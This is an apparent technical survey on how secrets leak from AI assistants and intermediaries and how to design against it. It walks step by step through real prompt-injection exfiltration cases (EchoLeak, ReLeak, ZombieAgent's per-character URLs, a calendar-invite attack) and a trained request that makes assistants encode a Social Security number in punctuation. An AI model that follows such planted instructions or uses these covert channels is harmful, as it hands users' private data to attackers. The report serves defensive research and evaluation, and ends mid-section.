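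For some models, telling the writer to focus on a decoy, a second and harmless word, instead of the secret made the secret harder to detect. For Llama 4, the score for the real secret fell from 79% to 51%, while the decoy became detectable in 71% of comparisons. The score fell by only 16 to 19 points for DeepSeek and Claude Opus 4.6, and the method failed for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across five models, guessers still named the real word in 12 of 75 trials, so a decoy is too unreliable to protect anything important.

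Larger models leaked more here too. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, while one with 70 billion scored 84%. But small models tend to state secrets outright more often, so this result alone is not a reason to choose one.

### Traces of personal facts in ordinary messages

An assistant with a memory of its user's life is a more realistic case than a model with a secret word. Fairoze and colleagues took 15 facts about one invented person, put a random selection of them into Claude Opus 4.6's context window, and had it write routine messages on that person's behalf. A decoder trained on such messages then predicted whether each fact was in the context window.

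The researchers measured the decoder's advantage, which is the share of facts it correctly reports as present minus the share it wrongly reports as present. Random guessing gives an advantage of zero. The trained decoder reached 0.319, and a language model that just read each message and looked for the fact, as most privacy tests do, reached 0.058.

In one email, the model attributed a drop in the person's productivity to four days of leave for court hearings. Both methods detected that fact. The context window also contained a note about two books on adoption, which the email never mentioned, and only the decoder detected it.

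The attack is still a long way from reading someone's memory. The decoder identified 64% of the facts that were present, but also reported 32% of those that were absent. At the reading model's false-alarm rate of 2.4%, the decoder found 14% of the present facts, while the reading model found 8%. The attacker also has to know the fact in advance and can test only whether it was present. The test covered a single user profile, so the figures could be quite different for other people.

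An attentive reader can notice some traces without a trained decoder. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that arranged hotels, travel and meals for ten invented users. In one example, the assistant never mentions diabetes but asks the hotel for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. A second model, playing a curious recipient who asks no leading questions, read each reply and made up to three guesses about the sender's private attributes.

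The recipient could also guess correctly by luck or from unrelated details. The researchers therefore repeated each task without the sensitive records and subtracted the rate at which the recipient named the attribute anyway. They counted a case as a leak if any of five replies gave the attribute away. With a prompt that told the assistant not to overshare, the results for three recent models were:

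| Model | Attribute stated | Attribute inferred |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% |

A test that counted only stated secrets would have passed all three. Setting GPT-6.1 Sol to reason for longer did not reduce the inferences. Removing the name of the condition from the user's records did not reduce them either, because a list of insulin and glucose monitors was enough to prompt the same requests.

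These leaks are easier to prevent than statistical ones. The assistant can ask whether the room has a refrigerator without mentioning medicine, and the software can withhold health records from tasks that do not need them.

### When the attack works and when it fails

Fairoze and colleagues' attack for recovering secret numbers depends on conditions that many real secrets do not meet. The attacker must know how long the number is, because the decoder produces a fixed number of digits. The instructions must single out the value to protect, since a general request for discretion gives the model no specific number to avoid. The secret must also come from a limited set of values, so that the attacker can practise on a good sample of them.

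A crowded context window also helps hide a secret on some models. When the secret was one line in a file of personal notes, surrounded by a biography full of other numbers, exact recovery of two-digit secrets fell from 49% to 1% on GPT-5.4 and from 38% to 3% on Claude Opus 4.6 (chance was 1%). On Gemini 3.1 Pro, recovery was 54% in the simplest case and 60% in the crowded one, so clutter is not a reliable defence.

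A four-digit door code is therefore a plausible target, and so is a yes/no fact about a known person. An unpublished invention described over ten pages is much harder to recover, because the attacker has no list of possible inventions to practise on. But a rival may need only one yes/no fact about it, such as whether it uses a certain material, and could practise on sample descriptions written with and without that material. Fairoze and colleagues did not test secrets of this kind, and their closest evidence is the experiment with 15 personal facts.

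The attacker must also be able to identify and query the model. Keeping the model secret gives limited protection, because decoders trained on one leaky model partly worked on others. If participants publicly agree on a model, as they usually do when they want to check it, the attacker can easily identify and query it.

All these attackers only read what the model happens to write. Fairoze and colleagues also extracted whole Social Security numbers from personal assistants, but they used prompt injection to make the model encode the digits.

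A complete defence would make each possible reply almost equally likely whatever the secret is. Fairoze and colleagues suggest training a model to write a protected number exactly as often as any other, which is feasible only for a small, known set of secrets. Differential privacy guarantees a version of this for arbitrary text, but according to *InvisibleInk* (2025), earlier methods needed at least 100 times the usual computation to produce usable long texts. Restricting the output to a few agreed answers takes much less computation and limits what any decoder can learn.

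### How to test a system for traces

Anyone who builds an intermediary can run the guessing game on their own system. They draw secrets at random from a realistic range and put them into the system one at a time, leaving everything else unchanged. Without random selection, a decoder could learn from some other feature that happens to accompany certain secrets. Some runs should contain no secret, as in InferPriv, to show how often a guesser would name the right value without it.

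For each secret, the tester sends the kinds of request that participants could send, including unhelpful ones such as a demand for a hundred random numbers. The tester should record everything an adversary could observe, including the wording and length of each reply, refusals and delays.

The tester then trains a decoder on part of this record and tries it on the rest. A language model that reads the replies and judges whether they reveal anything is a useful first check, but it can miss a lot, as the experiment with personal facts shows. The tester should choose the best decoder and the best request before looking at the final test data, since the best of many combinations will look good partly by luck. For a large set of secrets, the final test should use values the decoder has never seen. For a small set, such as all two-digit numbers, a real attacker could train a decoder on every value,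 so the tester should too.

*F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) explains how to estimate Smith's measure of leakage, log₂(V′/V), from such a test, using the decoder's success rate as V′. For the decoder that found 82% of four-digit secrets, where a blind guess succeeds once in 10,000 tries, the estimated leak is 13.0 bits out of a possible 13.3.

This is a minimum because a better decoder might find more. No method is best for every system, so Cherubin and colleagues recommend trying several. If the system has only a few possible answers, the tester can count how often each one follows each secret. Counting fails for free text because replies rarely repeat, so the decoder has to learn from similar replies. In one of their simulated systems, with 10,000 possible outputs, counting needed 35,016 examples for an accurate estimate, while a method based on similarity needed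 333.

Mistakes in the test can also make it look as if a secret leaked when it didn't. To check for this, the tester can shuffle the secrets among the replies and retrain the decoder, which should then do no better than chance. Fairoze and colleagues got this result when they tried it. If a language model has to choose between two texts, it should see each pair in both orders, because it may favor one position. In Holtzman and West's single-order trials, DeepSeek picked the first story 76% of the time, regardless of where the secret was.

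A test that finds no leaks still leaves room for some. If each trial leaks with probability p, the chance of n independent trials without a leak is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest leak rate that is still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

This is why Yuan and colleagues' 48 clean answers could not rule out a leak rate of about 6%. It takes 299 clean trials to show a rate below 1%, and 2,995 to show one below 0.1%. The trials must be independent, so a hundred comparisons between the same few stories do not count as a hundred trials.

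Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thorough the detection methods were. Here that means asking what counted as a leak. Finding no statement of the secret in 2,995 answers shows that the model rarely states it, but doesn't show what a decoder could infer from those answers.

A decoder that performs at chance also doesn't rule out a leak. If it chooses between two secrets 1,000 times and is right in exactly half the cases, its true success rate could still be 53%. The "Certainly" signal was that weak in a single reply, yet it identified the secret 97% of the time after 1,001 replies. The test should therefore give the decoder as many replies per secret as a real adversary could collect, and the finished system should not allow more replies per secret than were tested.

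## When the data contains instructions

In prompt injection, text enters a model's context window as data, for example in an email or a research plan, and the model follows it as an instruction. Someone who can insert such text may be able to choose what the model reveals, while someone who can only read the model's replies has to infer the secret from any traces it leaves in them.

### Why models follow instructions in data

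Databases once had a similar weakness. A customer could type a command into the field for their name, and the database would run it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database treats the name as a name whatever it contains.

A language model receives the operator's prompt, the user's question and any documents as a single sequence of tokens in its context window. Special markers show where one part ends and the next begins, and training makes the model more likely to follow the operator than a document. But the markers are tokens too, and the preference is learned, so it may fail on text unlike the training examples. Reddy and Gujral point out in *EchoLeak* (2025) that a program can't check ordinary language against a fixed format, as it could check a date or a price.

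Whether a sentence is an instruction also depends on the task. "Send me the list of open projects by Friday" is content if the user asks for a summary of the email, but an instruction if the user says "deal with this email". A filter that takes only the email as input cannot distinguish the two cases.

The damage comes from the model being allowed to see things that the writer of the text is not. A stranger who emails an employee has no right to read the company's files, but the employee's AI assistant does. If the assistant follows instructions in the email, the stranger can use its access. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) calls this an "LLM scope violation".

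### An outsider's text and a participant's text

Data theft by prompt injection requires three things, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a way to send data out. An AI intermediary always has access to private data, and it is exposed to hostile text whenever a participant might be dishonest. Whether it has a way to send data out depends on who the attacker is.

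An outsider, such as a job applicant whose CV the model reads, does not see the model's output and needs another way to get the information out, perhaps a web request. The outsider also has to get the text into the context window, which the operator can make harder by excluding material from strangers. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft added options of this kind to its assistant, though using them means ignoring some useful messages.

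A participant already has a way to get instructions to the model and information out of it, because the model must read their submission to do its job and the agreed result goes to them anyway. If the participants have agreed on the model and the prompt, a dishonest one can also test attacks on a private copy until one works. A strict input format, such as a 32-bit integer, prevents these attacks when the input is a number, but a research plan can't be submitted in that form.

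Suppose that research groups A and B submit their plans to an intermediary that answers YES if the plans overlap and NO otherwise. B would also like to know whether A will file a patent this year, and considers both possibilities equally likely. B therefore adds a passage to its plan that looks like a glossary but redefines "overlap" so that the answer depends on A's filing date. The participants agreed on the function

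y = F(x_A, x_B),

where x_A and x_B are the two plans. If the model adopts B's definition, it instead computes

y = g(x_A),

where B has chosen g.

The answer passes the filter in both cases because it is a valid YES or NO, and it can at most double B's chance of guessing a secret. Under F, the answer would probably have revealed little about the patent, leaving B's chance of guessing correctly near 50%, but under g that chance rises to 100%. The output constraint still limits the leak to one bit, but B can now choose what that bit reveals.

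By doing this, B loses the honest answer, at least for that run. A may lose more, because the false verdict might lead A to abandon a project that nobody else was working on. A can't discover the trick by reading B's submission, since the intermediary exists to keep that submission private.

Requiring each participant to fix their submission in advance with a hash limits B to one chosen question and lets an auditor check the original text if there is a dispute. It does not remove the planted passage.

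A legitimate business can also send hostile text to an agent it is dealing with. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that sought local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company had used these prompts to combat abuse. A company whose agent uses another firm's service should therefore treat everything the service returns as untrusted, even if the firm is well known.

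### How outsiders got data out of real products

EchoLeak, which Ravia's team at the company Aim Security found in January 2025, shows how many safeguards one attack can pass. The target was Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's mailbox, files and chats to answer questions. The attack worked as follows:

1. The attacker emailed an employee. The email contained instructions worded as if for its human reader and never mentioned AI, so Microsoft's detector for prompt injection let it through.
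2. The employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. To make this more likely, the email was long and had sections on many office topics.
3. Copilot followed the instructions, took the most sensitive information in its context window and put it into a web address in its reply. A filter removed outside links from replies, but it did not recognise a less common way of writing them.
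4. The address belonged to an image, which the employee's browser tried to load automatically, so nobody had to click.
5. The browser was allowed to load images only from approved sites. One of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it received, and it passed the request, with the secret inside, to the attacker's server.

The email also included an instruction never to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image. Ravia knew of no setting a company could have used to prevent the attack.

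Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known use of prompt injection to take data from a product in real use, but Willison calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The two views are compatible, because EchoLeak was new mainly in that the victim did not have to click on anything.

Later attacks found other ways to deliver instructions and extract data. In Varonis' *Reprompt*, published in January 2026, the instructions were in a link to Microsoft's own site that filled in a prompt and submitted it when the page loaded. Copilot's consumer version removed sensitive data from the first web request it made but not from later ones, so the researchers asked it to do everything twice. Their server could then base each new instruction on Copilot's previous answer, even after the user had closed the chat, so nobody could tell from the original prompt what data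 the attack would take.

The same month, The Hacker News reported a flaw in Google's assistant Gemini. An attacker put instructions into a calendar invitation, and they took effect when the user asked Gemini about their schedule. Gemini then wrote a summary of the user's private meetings into a new calendar event and gave the user a harmless reply. Under many companies' configurations, the attacker could read the new event. SecurityWeek adds that any user might have given the same instructions, which makes them very hard to detect from their wording.

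Blocking one way of leaking data often leaves another open. In an earlier attack on ChatGPT, researchers at the security company Radware had it add stolen data to the end of a web address. OpenAI responded by preventing ChatGPT from changing addresses. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes how one of those researchers, Zvika Babo, got around this rule with an attack called ZombieAgent. Babo supplied a complete address for each of the 26 letters, the 10 digits and a space, and ChatGPT spelled out the data by opening the matching addresses in order. No address contained a secret, but each visit could reveal one of 37 characters, or about 5.2 bits.

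Data can leak through channels that don't look like communication. TechRadar's *OpenAI patches flaw allowing silent data leakage from ChatGPT conversations* reports that in February OpenAI closed one that used domain-name lookups, the queries a computer makes to find a website's numerical address. Instructions can also remain in effect after the conversation in which they arrive. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* describes an August attack that planted instructions in Copilot's long-term memory.

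The most recent case, ReLeak, comes from the researchers who found EchoLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that they used AI agents to write and test malicious emails, and that Microsoft's detector failed to stop them. They found three ways to get a secret out of Copilot. Bing fetched an image whose address contained the secret. Microsoft's background software opened an address inside a document that Copilot had created. Copilot also ran code that contacted an outside server, although Microsoft's documentation stated that code ran in an environment with no outgoing connections. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, Copilot did not follow direct instructions, but it did follow ones that resembled legitimate requests.

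| Attack | Entry | Exit | Data at risk | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Image address | Anything in Copilot's context window, including chats and files | Microsoft, May 2025 |
| ZombieAgent | Email | Series of prepared web addresses | Data from connected services such as Gmail and Google Drive | OpenAI, December 2025 |
| Reprompt | Link containing a prompt | Web requests | Location, plans, recent files, past conversations | Microsoft, January 2026 |
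| Gemini calendar flaw | Calendar invitation | New calendar event | Private meetings | Google, by January 2026 |
| ReLeak | Email | Image address, created document, or running code | Emails, documents, financial information | Microsoft, September to November 2026 |

Researchers found all five, and neither they nor Microsoft knew of any customer harmed by EchoLeak or ReLeak. The cases therefore show that such attacks are possible, but not how often criminals carry them out. Repairs can also take months. The researchers reported the last ReLeak flaw on 20 August, and Microsoft finished the repairs on 15 November, so at least one flaw stayed open for 87 days or more after Microsoft knew about it.

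Every exit in the table depended on the assistant's connections to other services. An intermediary without those connections would have closed them all, but a participant who receives the agreed answer could still use it to get secrets out.

### A Social Security number in punctuation

Free-text answers give a participant much more room to extract a secret than a YES or NO does. Fairoze and colleagues' experiment with personal assistants measured how far an attacker can exploit this. The attacker makes the model encode the secret in a chosen feature of its reply, in this case the number of exclamation marks, whereas in their other attacks the attacker looks for accidental traces.

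The researchers put a random nine-digit Social Security number into an assistant's file about its user and added up to 256,000 tokens of invented journal entries, financial records and health notes. They tested ten numbers at each of seven context sizes, for 70 trials per model. When they simply asked for the number, in five different ways, neither Claude Opus 4.6 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro disclosed any part of the number in about 350 attempts each.

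The researchers then trained a small model to write a better request. The model paraphrased an instruction to use as many exclamation marks as the first digit. It received a reward when the reply had the right count and a penalty when it didn't. After training on 500 other numbers, it produced wording that would puzzle most people but that the assistants usually followed. A short second message asked for the remaining eight digits in the same form.

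| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests that revealed any digit | 0% | 0% |
| First digit recovered | 97.1% | 88.6% |
| Other eight digits recovered, where the first succeeded | 76.5% | 46.8% |
| Whole number recovered, out of all trials | 74% | 41% |

Adding more text around the number did not reliably protect it. For Claude Opus 4.6, success with the last eight digits fell from 92.1% with up to 16,000 tokens of added text to 56.7% with 64,000 or more, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro it rose from 40.6% to 53.3%.

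A word filter looks for the secret itself, perhaps by searching for any run of nine digits, so it would miss a number encoded in a row of exclamation marks. If a designer limited exclamation marks, the attacker could use line breaks, sentence lengths or the first letters of words instead. A nine-digit number holds only about 30 bits, and a 100-token reply can carry many times that. The Hacker News describes a simpler version, in which researchers extracted an assistant's hidden instructions by having it encode them and write the result into form fields.

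The experiment supports this argument better for Gemini than for Claude. In 69 of its 70 trials, Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote the number in plain digits while working out how to encode it. A basic filter would have caught those replies if it checked everything the attacker could see. Gemini 3.1 Pro never wrote the number openly.

Fairoze and colleagues argue that an attacker can train against any particular filter. Their method allows this, since the reward could include a penalty for replies that the filter blocks. However, they did not run the attack against a working filter, so they don't show how much harder a filter would make it. An output constraint, by contrast, leaves less room for any encoding. If the assistant could answer only YES or NO, the attacker would need at least 30 answers to get the entire number.

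### Defences inside the model

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in documents. The results above suggest that this training works best against requests that resemble the training examples. Both assistants refused every direct request for the Social Security number, including one that told them to ignore their previous instructions, but revealed it when the request was indirect.

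Duddu and He had more success with training when they combined it with a second model that checked the answers. However, their test counted only recognisable names, places and dates in free text, so it would have missed a date encoded in exclamation marks.

A detector is a separate model that reads incoming text and blocks suspected injections. Microsoft's detector failed to stop either EchoLeak or ReLeak. Ravia explains that good collections of real injections are scarce, while an attacker can vary the topic, tone and language endlessly. The detector also has to let ordinary documents through. Suppose one email in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 99% of hostile emails and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Only about one in a hundred flagged emails would be hostile, and the operator would soon be tempted to make the detector less strict.

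Detection is probably even harder for an intermediary that reads contracts or business plans. Contracts consist largely of instructions, and they normally include definitions like the one group B planted. The detector would have to judge whether a passage is meant to change the intermediary's task, which requires much the same understanding that the main model failed to show.

Delimiters are labels around untrusted text. Reddy and Gujral recommend wrapping text from outside the company in tags and telling the model never to carry out commands inside them. This separation is softer than the hard one they describe, because the tags are just more text, which the model tends to respect but is not forced to. An attacker can also write a false closing tag, so ordinary code has to remove any tags from the document before adding its own. Delimiters take almost no effort to add and give the model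 useful information, but Reddy and Gujral did not test whether they would have stopped EchoLeak.

Filters on the model's output can be useful too, but EchoLeak got past one by using a link format it missed, and Reprompt got past one that checked only the first request. ZombieAgent got past a rule that OpenAI had introduced specifically to stop its predecessor. Each safeguard blocked the attack its designers had in mind, but the attackers then changed their method.

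### Why a low success rate is weak comfort

If injections succeed against a model 1% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker has a 50% chance of at least one success in 69 attempts and a 95% chance in 299. Someone who sends one email to each of 1,000 employees is almost certain to succeed at least once. Retrying also takes little effort. In ReLeak, AI agents did the retrying, and the Reprompt instructions told Copilot to start again whenever something blocked it, so a single click could produce many attempts.

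Real attempts are not independent, which often makes matters worse. An average success rate of 1% over a hundred different attacks could mean that each works once in a hundred tries, or that one always works and the other 99 never do. In the second case, an attacker who finds the one that works may be able to use it against everyone who uses the model. In Fairoze and colleagues' experiment, one trained request per model worked on all ten numbers and at every context size.

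A published attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether the testers designed their attacks against the defence being tested, how many tries they had, and how often the best attack worked. A low rate on a fixed list of old attacks is weak evidence that the defence will stop someone who writes a new one.

Limiting the number of runs helps against an outsider who has to experiment on the live system, because the operator can notice repeated failures and block the sender. It helps much less against a participant. Even if the agreement allows only one submission and one answer, a participant can test thousands of versions in private on invented data when the model and prompt are public, then submit the best one. That submission will be about as likely to succeed as the best attack the participant could find, so the participants should choose the output constraint on the assumption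 that it will succeed.

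## Limiting the damage by design

If participants have to assume that a hostile submission will fool the model, they should build the system so that a fooled model can do little harm. Ordinary code then has to control what the model reads, what actions it can cause and what leaves the system.

### Removing data before the model sees it

An assistant that books a restaurant needs to know its user's phone number and perhaps an allergy, but not their medical history. If the assistant decides what to share while it talks to the restaurant, the restaurant can try to talk it into sharing more. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker that invents a new situation, such as an alien invasion in which the user's data will save the Earth. After a single such message, a Gemini Ultra agent protected 45% of the user's private data, down from 94%.

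Their remedy, data minimisation, divides the work between two models. Before the conversation starts, a model called the minimiser reads the user's task and full profile and selects the items the task needs. A second model then talks to the restaurant with only those items in its context window. The minimiser never receives the restaurant's messages, so no story the restaurant tells can change its selection, and only the user can widen the task. Under the same attack, this design protected 97% of the private data.

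The minimiser is a model, so it can still select the wrong items, but the attacker can't cause its mistakes. The test was fairly easy because it used invented profiles already divided into labelled fields, with one question per conversation. A paragraph of a real contract may contain both a fact the task needs and one it doesn't.

Data that a task doesn't need is risky even without a clever attacker. *PRISM* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested four agents that shared one growing context while working on software tasks. An agent that opened a settings file to fix a bug could expose a secret key to every agent after it. Without a defence, 71.2% of tasks leaked a secret, and the rate was almost the same whether the user's prompt applied low pressure (70.4%) or high pressure (73.5%).

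Research groups A and B could each run a minimiser on their own computers before submitting their plans. Each minimiser would have access to the agreed question but not the other group's plan. If A's minimiser removes the patent filing date, the false glossary in B's plan cannot make the model reveal it. But A's minimiser can't determine which research details will matter for the comparison, so it has to leave most of them in.

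### Labels for secrecy and trust

Information flow control protects data that can't be removed. Each piece of data carries a label. Ordinary code uses these labels to label anything derived from the data, and blocks flows that the labels forbid. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses a secrecy label listing who may read the data and a trust label recording whether an attacker could have tampered with it.

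A result inherits the strictest label of its inputs. If z is derived from x and y, then

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y),

and z is trusted only if x and y both are. For example, if the director and the personnel office may read a salary list, and the director and the engineers may read a budget, only the director may read a report based on both.

The code normally applies this rule to everything a model writes, using the labels of everything in its context window. If a model has read a secret email, the code labels even a later "good morning" as secret, because it can't reliably tell when harmless-looking wording carries traces of a secret.

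### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise the week's emails about a project and send the summary to her manager. One email is from a stranger and contains an instruction to forward the newest message in the mailbox to an outside address. A system with information flow control could handle the request as follows:

1. A planning model sees only the employee's request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the emails, has them summarised and sends the summary to the manager.
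2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the emails and labels them as untrusted and readable only by their senders and recipients.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes the summary. The stranger's instruction may spoil the summary, but this model can't forward anything.
4. The interpreter stores the summary under the strictest label of the emails. The planning model never reads it.
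5. Before sending, the interpreter checks that the manager's address came from trusted text and that the policy allows her to receive the summary.

If the policy in step 5 required the manager to be a permitted reader of every email, a single message addressed only to the employee would block the summary. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) therefore let data leave if its recipients may read it or if the decision to send it was made in a trusted context. The employee asked for the summary herself, so the system sends it.

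In 2023, Willison proposed separating the planning model from a quarantined one. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, added the program, the interpreter and the labels. The labels record where each value came from and who may read it, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a successor that also checks the plan before it runs.

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, plans one step at a time. It hides untrusted results in variables, which the planning model can pass to tools without reading them. The model may open a variable, but the whole conversation then becomes untrusted and the policy blocks many later actions. The planning model can also have a quarantined model answer a question about the variable, with answers limited to yes or no, or to a choice from a list.

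### Security results and lost tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted prompt injections. An unprotected agent carried out 152 of the attacks. FIDES carried out 21 with its policy checks off and none with them on.

That zero is stronger evidence than a zero from a detector would be, because the checks do not depend on how the attacker words the instruction. But it covers only what the policy forbids. Costa and colleagues did not count attacks that altered a text without changing the agent's actions, and such an attack could be enough to make an intermediary give a false verdict.

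The checks also stopped a good deal of legitimate work. These are the shares of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Tasks | Unprotected agent | Same agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Messaging | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Task completion, weighted by the number of tasks, fell from 82% for the unprotected agent to 52% for FIDES. Many of the banking failures were intentional, because the system can't distinguish an injection from a user's request to read a file and follow its instructions.

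Kolluri and colleagues object that such comparisons unfairly favor the unprotected agent, because real products ask the user before taking any action with consequences. They counted the tasks each agent could finish without asking. With the model o3-mini, the unprotected agent finished 24.3%, FIDES 50.1%, and their own system PRUDENTIA, which tells the planning model the policies, 59.1%. By this measure, the labels save the user work, since the user has to approve only the actions the code can't clear.

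Newer models also lose less performance under CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL without any policies on tasks about industrial equipment. Its completion rate was 21.6 percentage points lower than that of unprotected agents on average across five models, but only 13.4 points lower with the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the model had to write its program before seeing any data and so missed a necessary step. The loss is larger for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found that protected agents of this kind kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

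An intermediary that answers one agreed question should avoid most of this loss, because it always follows the same steps. It reads the submissions, compares them and releases an answer. The participants can write and inspect a program for these steps themselves, so they don't need a planning model.

### When one agent instructs another

Protecting each agent separately isn't enough if the agents give each other instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address as well. The agent that queried the database and the one that coordinated the work both treated this text as data. But the coordinator inserted the summary, which included the planted instruction, into its request to the agent that sends messages.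 That agent trusted the whole request as its user's instruction and emailed the data to the outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. To prevent it, they give each request separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without protection, 0.2% when each agent had its own protection, and none of 4,745 cases with separate channels.

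The attacks came from a fixed list, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without protection, so the absence of successful attacks is weak evidence for the design. The argument behind the design is more convincing, because untrusted text cannot enter another agent's instructions as long as the interpreter tracks it correctly. When two companies' agents negotiate, each should likewise treat everything from the other as data, including polite requests.

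### Why an intermediary has to make an exception

In the email example, the employee could authorise the release because the emails were hers to share. An intermediary has no such user. Only A may read A's plan and only B may read B's, so for any result based on both,

readers(y) = {A} ∩ {B} = ∅.

Nobody may read the answer, not even a plain YES or NO.

This is not a quirk of the notation. The strongest goal of information flow control is noninterference, which means that changing a secret does not change anything an unauthorised observer sees. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, built a programming language for AI agents and proved a version of it for every program in the language, with the proof checked by computer. For B as the observer, it requires

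P(y | x_A, x_B) = P(y | x′_A, x_B)

for any two plans x_A and x′_A that A might submit. An intermediary that met this condition would give B the same answer whatever A was working on, which would make it useless.

The participants therefore need declassification, a deliberate, rule-bound release of something derived from secret data. *Agent libOS* (2026) cites a standard way to describe such a rule by what it releases, who may release it, and where in the system and when the release happens. For the research groups, the rule might let a program that both groups have approved send them one of three words, once, through one channel, after both have submitted their plans. *Agent libOS* ties each permission to one exact message and one recipient, so nobody can reuse it for a different message or recipient.

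Labels can ensure that information leaves only through this rule, but they don't make the rule a good one. If the rule allows "the model's summary of both plans", the system may track every label perfectly and still release A's filing date.

Some designs let a language model decide what is safe to release. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a separate model compares each proposed output with the protected records and approves it only if the two are unrelated in meaning. This test would block an honest verdict on two research plans, because the verdict is related to both. *GIF* (2026) traces which parts of the input most influenced an action and shows them to a model that allows or denies the action. In both designs, the protection again depends on a model's judgement, which an attacker can try to influence. *Agent libOS* more sensibly lets such models stop a release or refer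 it to someone else, but their approval alone is never enough to let it through.

### What typed fields gain over free text

A typed field accepts only a certain kind of value, such as a whole number in a fixed range or a choice from a list. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), a model may propose a value, but trusted code must convert it to a standard form, check it and issue the release. Free text never gets this approval and remains untrusted data.

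Suppose B has planted text in its plan that tells the model to reveal the month in which A will file its patent. How much B can learn depends on the form of the result:

| Form of the result | What B's text could make the model write | Most that one answer can leak | Could the result carry an instruction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-text summary | "Both plans concern batteries. A files in March." | Limited only by the length | Yes |
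| Similarity score from 0 to 100 | 3, for March | 6.7 bits | No |
| NO, NO RESULT or one of 12 agreed topics | The third topic, for March | 3.8 bits | No |

The last column matters if A's own assistant reads the result. A free-text summary could contain an instruction that B wrote for that assistant, while the number 3 could not.

The typed fields still leak the month, since they allow enough numbers and topics to encode it. It would help if each group also marked its topics on a form and the program rejected any topic not marked by both groups. If A had marked three topics, the model would have at most five possible answers, too few to distinguish twelve months.

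Typed fields are even more useful inside the system. The intermediary can read each plan in a separate call, with only that plan and the agreed prompt in the context window, and have the model fill in a form. Ordinary code then compares the two forms:

y = F(T(x_A), T(x_B)),

where T is the step that turns a plan into a form. B's planted text can falsify B's own form, but B could do that anyway by lying. It can't affect how the model reads A's plan or change the comparison. The drawback is that the form has to capture whatever makes two projects similar. If it can't, both plans have to share a context window again, and only the output constraint limits what B can extract.

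FIDES labels record whether a value is a yes/no, a choice from a list or free text, and a policy may accept the first two where it would block free text. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their experiments, so their results don't show how well it works. Garby and colleagues add that an auditor of a particular run can't tell whether an accepted value was an intended release or a leak. Programs written in their own language have to state each exception explicitly.

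Sometimes no permitted option is both safe and sufficient for the task. Xu and colleagues tested their system of prepared messages on 400 cases, some of which had this problem. Unrestricted agents completed 86.5% of the tasks but exposed forbidden information in 58.4%. Agents limited to prepared messages completed 68.4% and exposed it in 4.2%. Other agents limited to prepared messages also had a running budget and could pass the calculation to a trusted broker, which returned only an approved result or a failure code. They used the broker in 41.6% of cases, completed 80.4% of the tasks and exposed forbidden information in 1.6%. The broker fills the role of an AI intermediary, and the result depends on the broker being trustworthy.

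### What can still go wrong

A quarantined model can still be misled by what it reads and give a wrong answer. Costa and colleagues mention an email that makes the model write an empty summary. Foerster and colleagues describe branch steering, in which hostile content can't add a step to the plan but influences which of the planned steps the system takes. In their example, an advertisement contains a fake cookie notice, and the agent clicks it because the plan includes dismissing such notices. An intermediary always has at least two planned outcomes, YES and NO, and steering it to one of them may be all B wants.

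Wrong answers can also occur without an attacker. In the industrial tests, agents sometimes couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones. Because the program had been written in advance, it carried on with the wrong figures. The code should therefore check that the data it receives matches the request.

**Information in whether and when something happens.** Labels follow data, but an action can reveal a secret without containing it. Garby and colleagues found a gap of this kind in CaMeL. Simplified, the program is:

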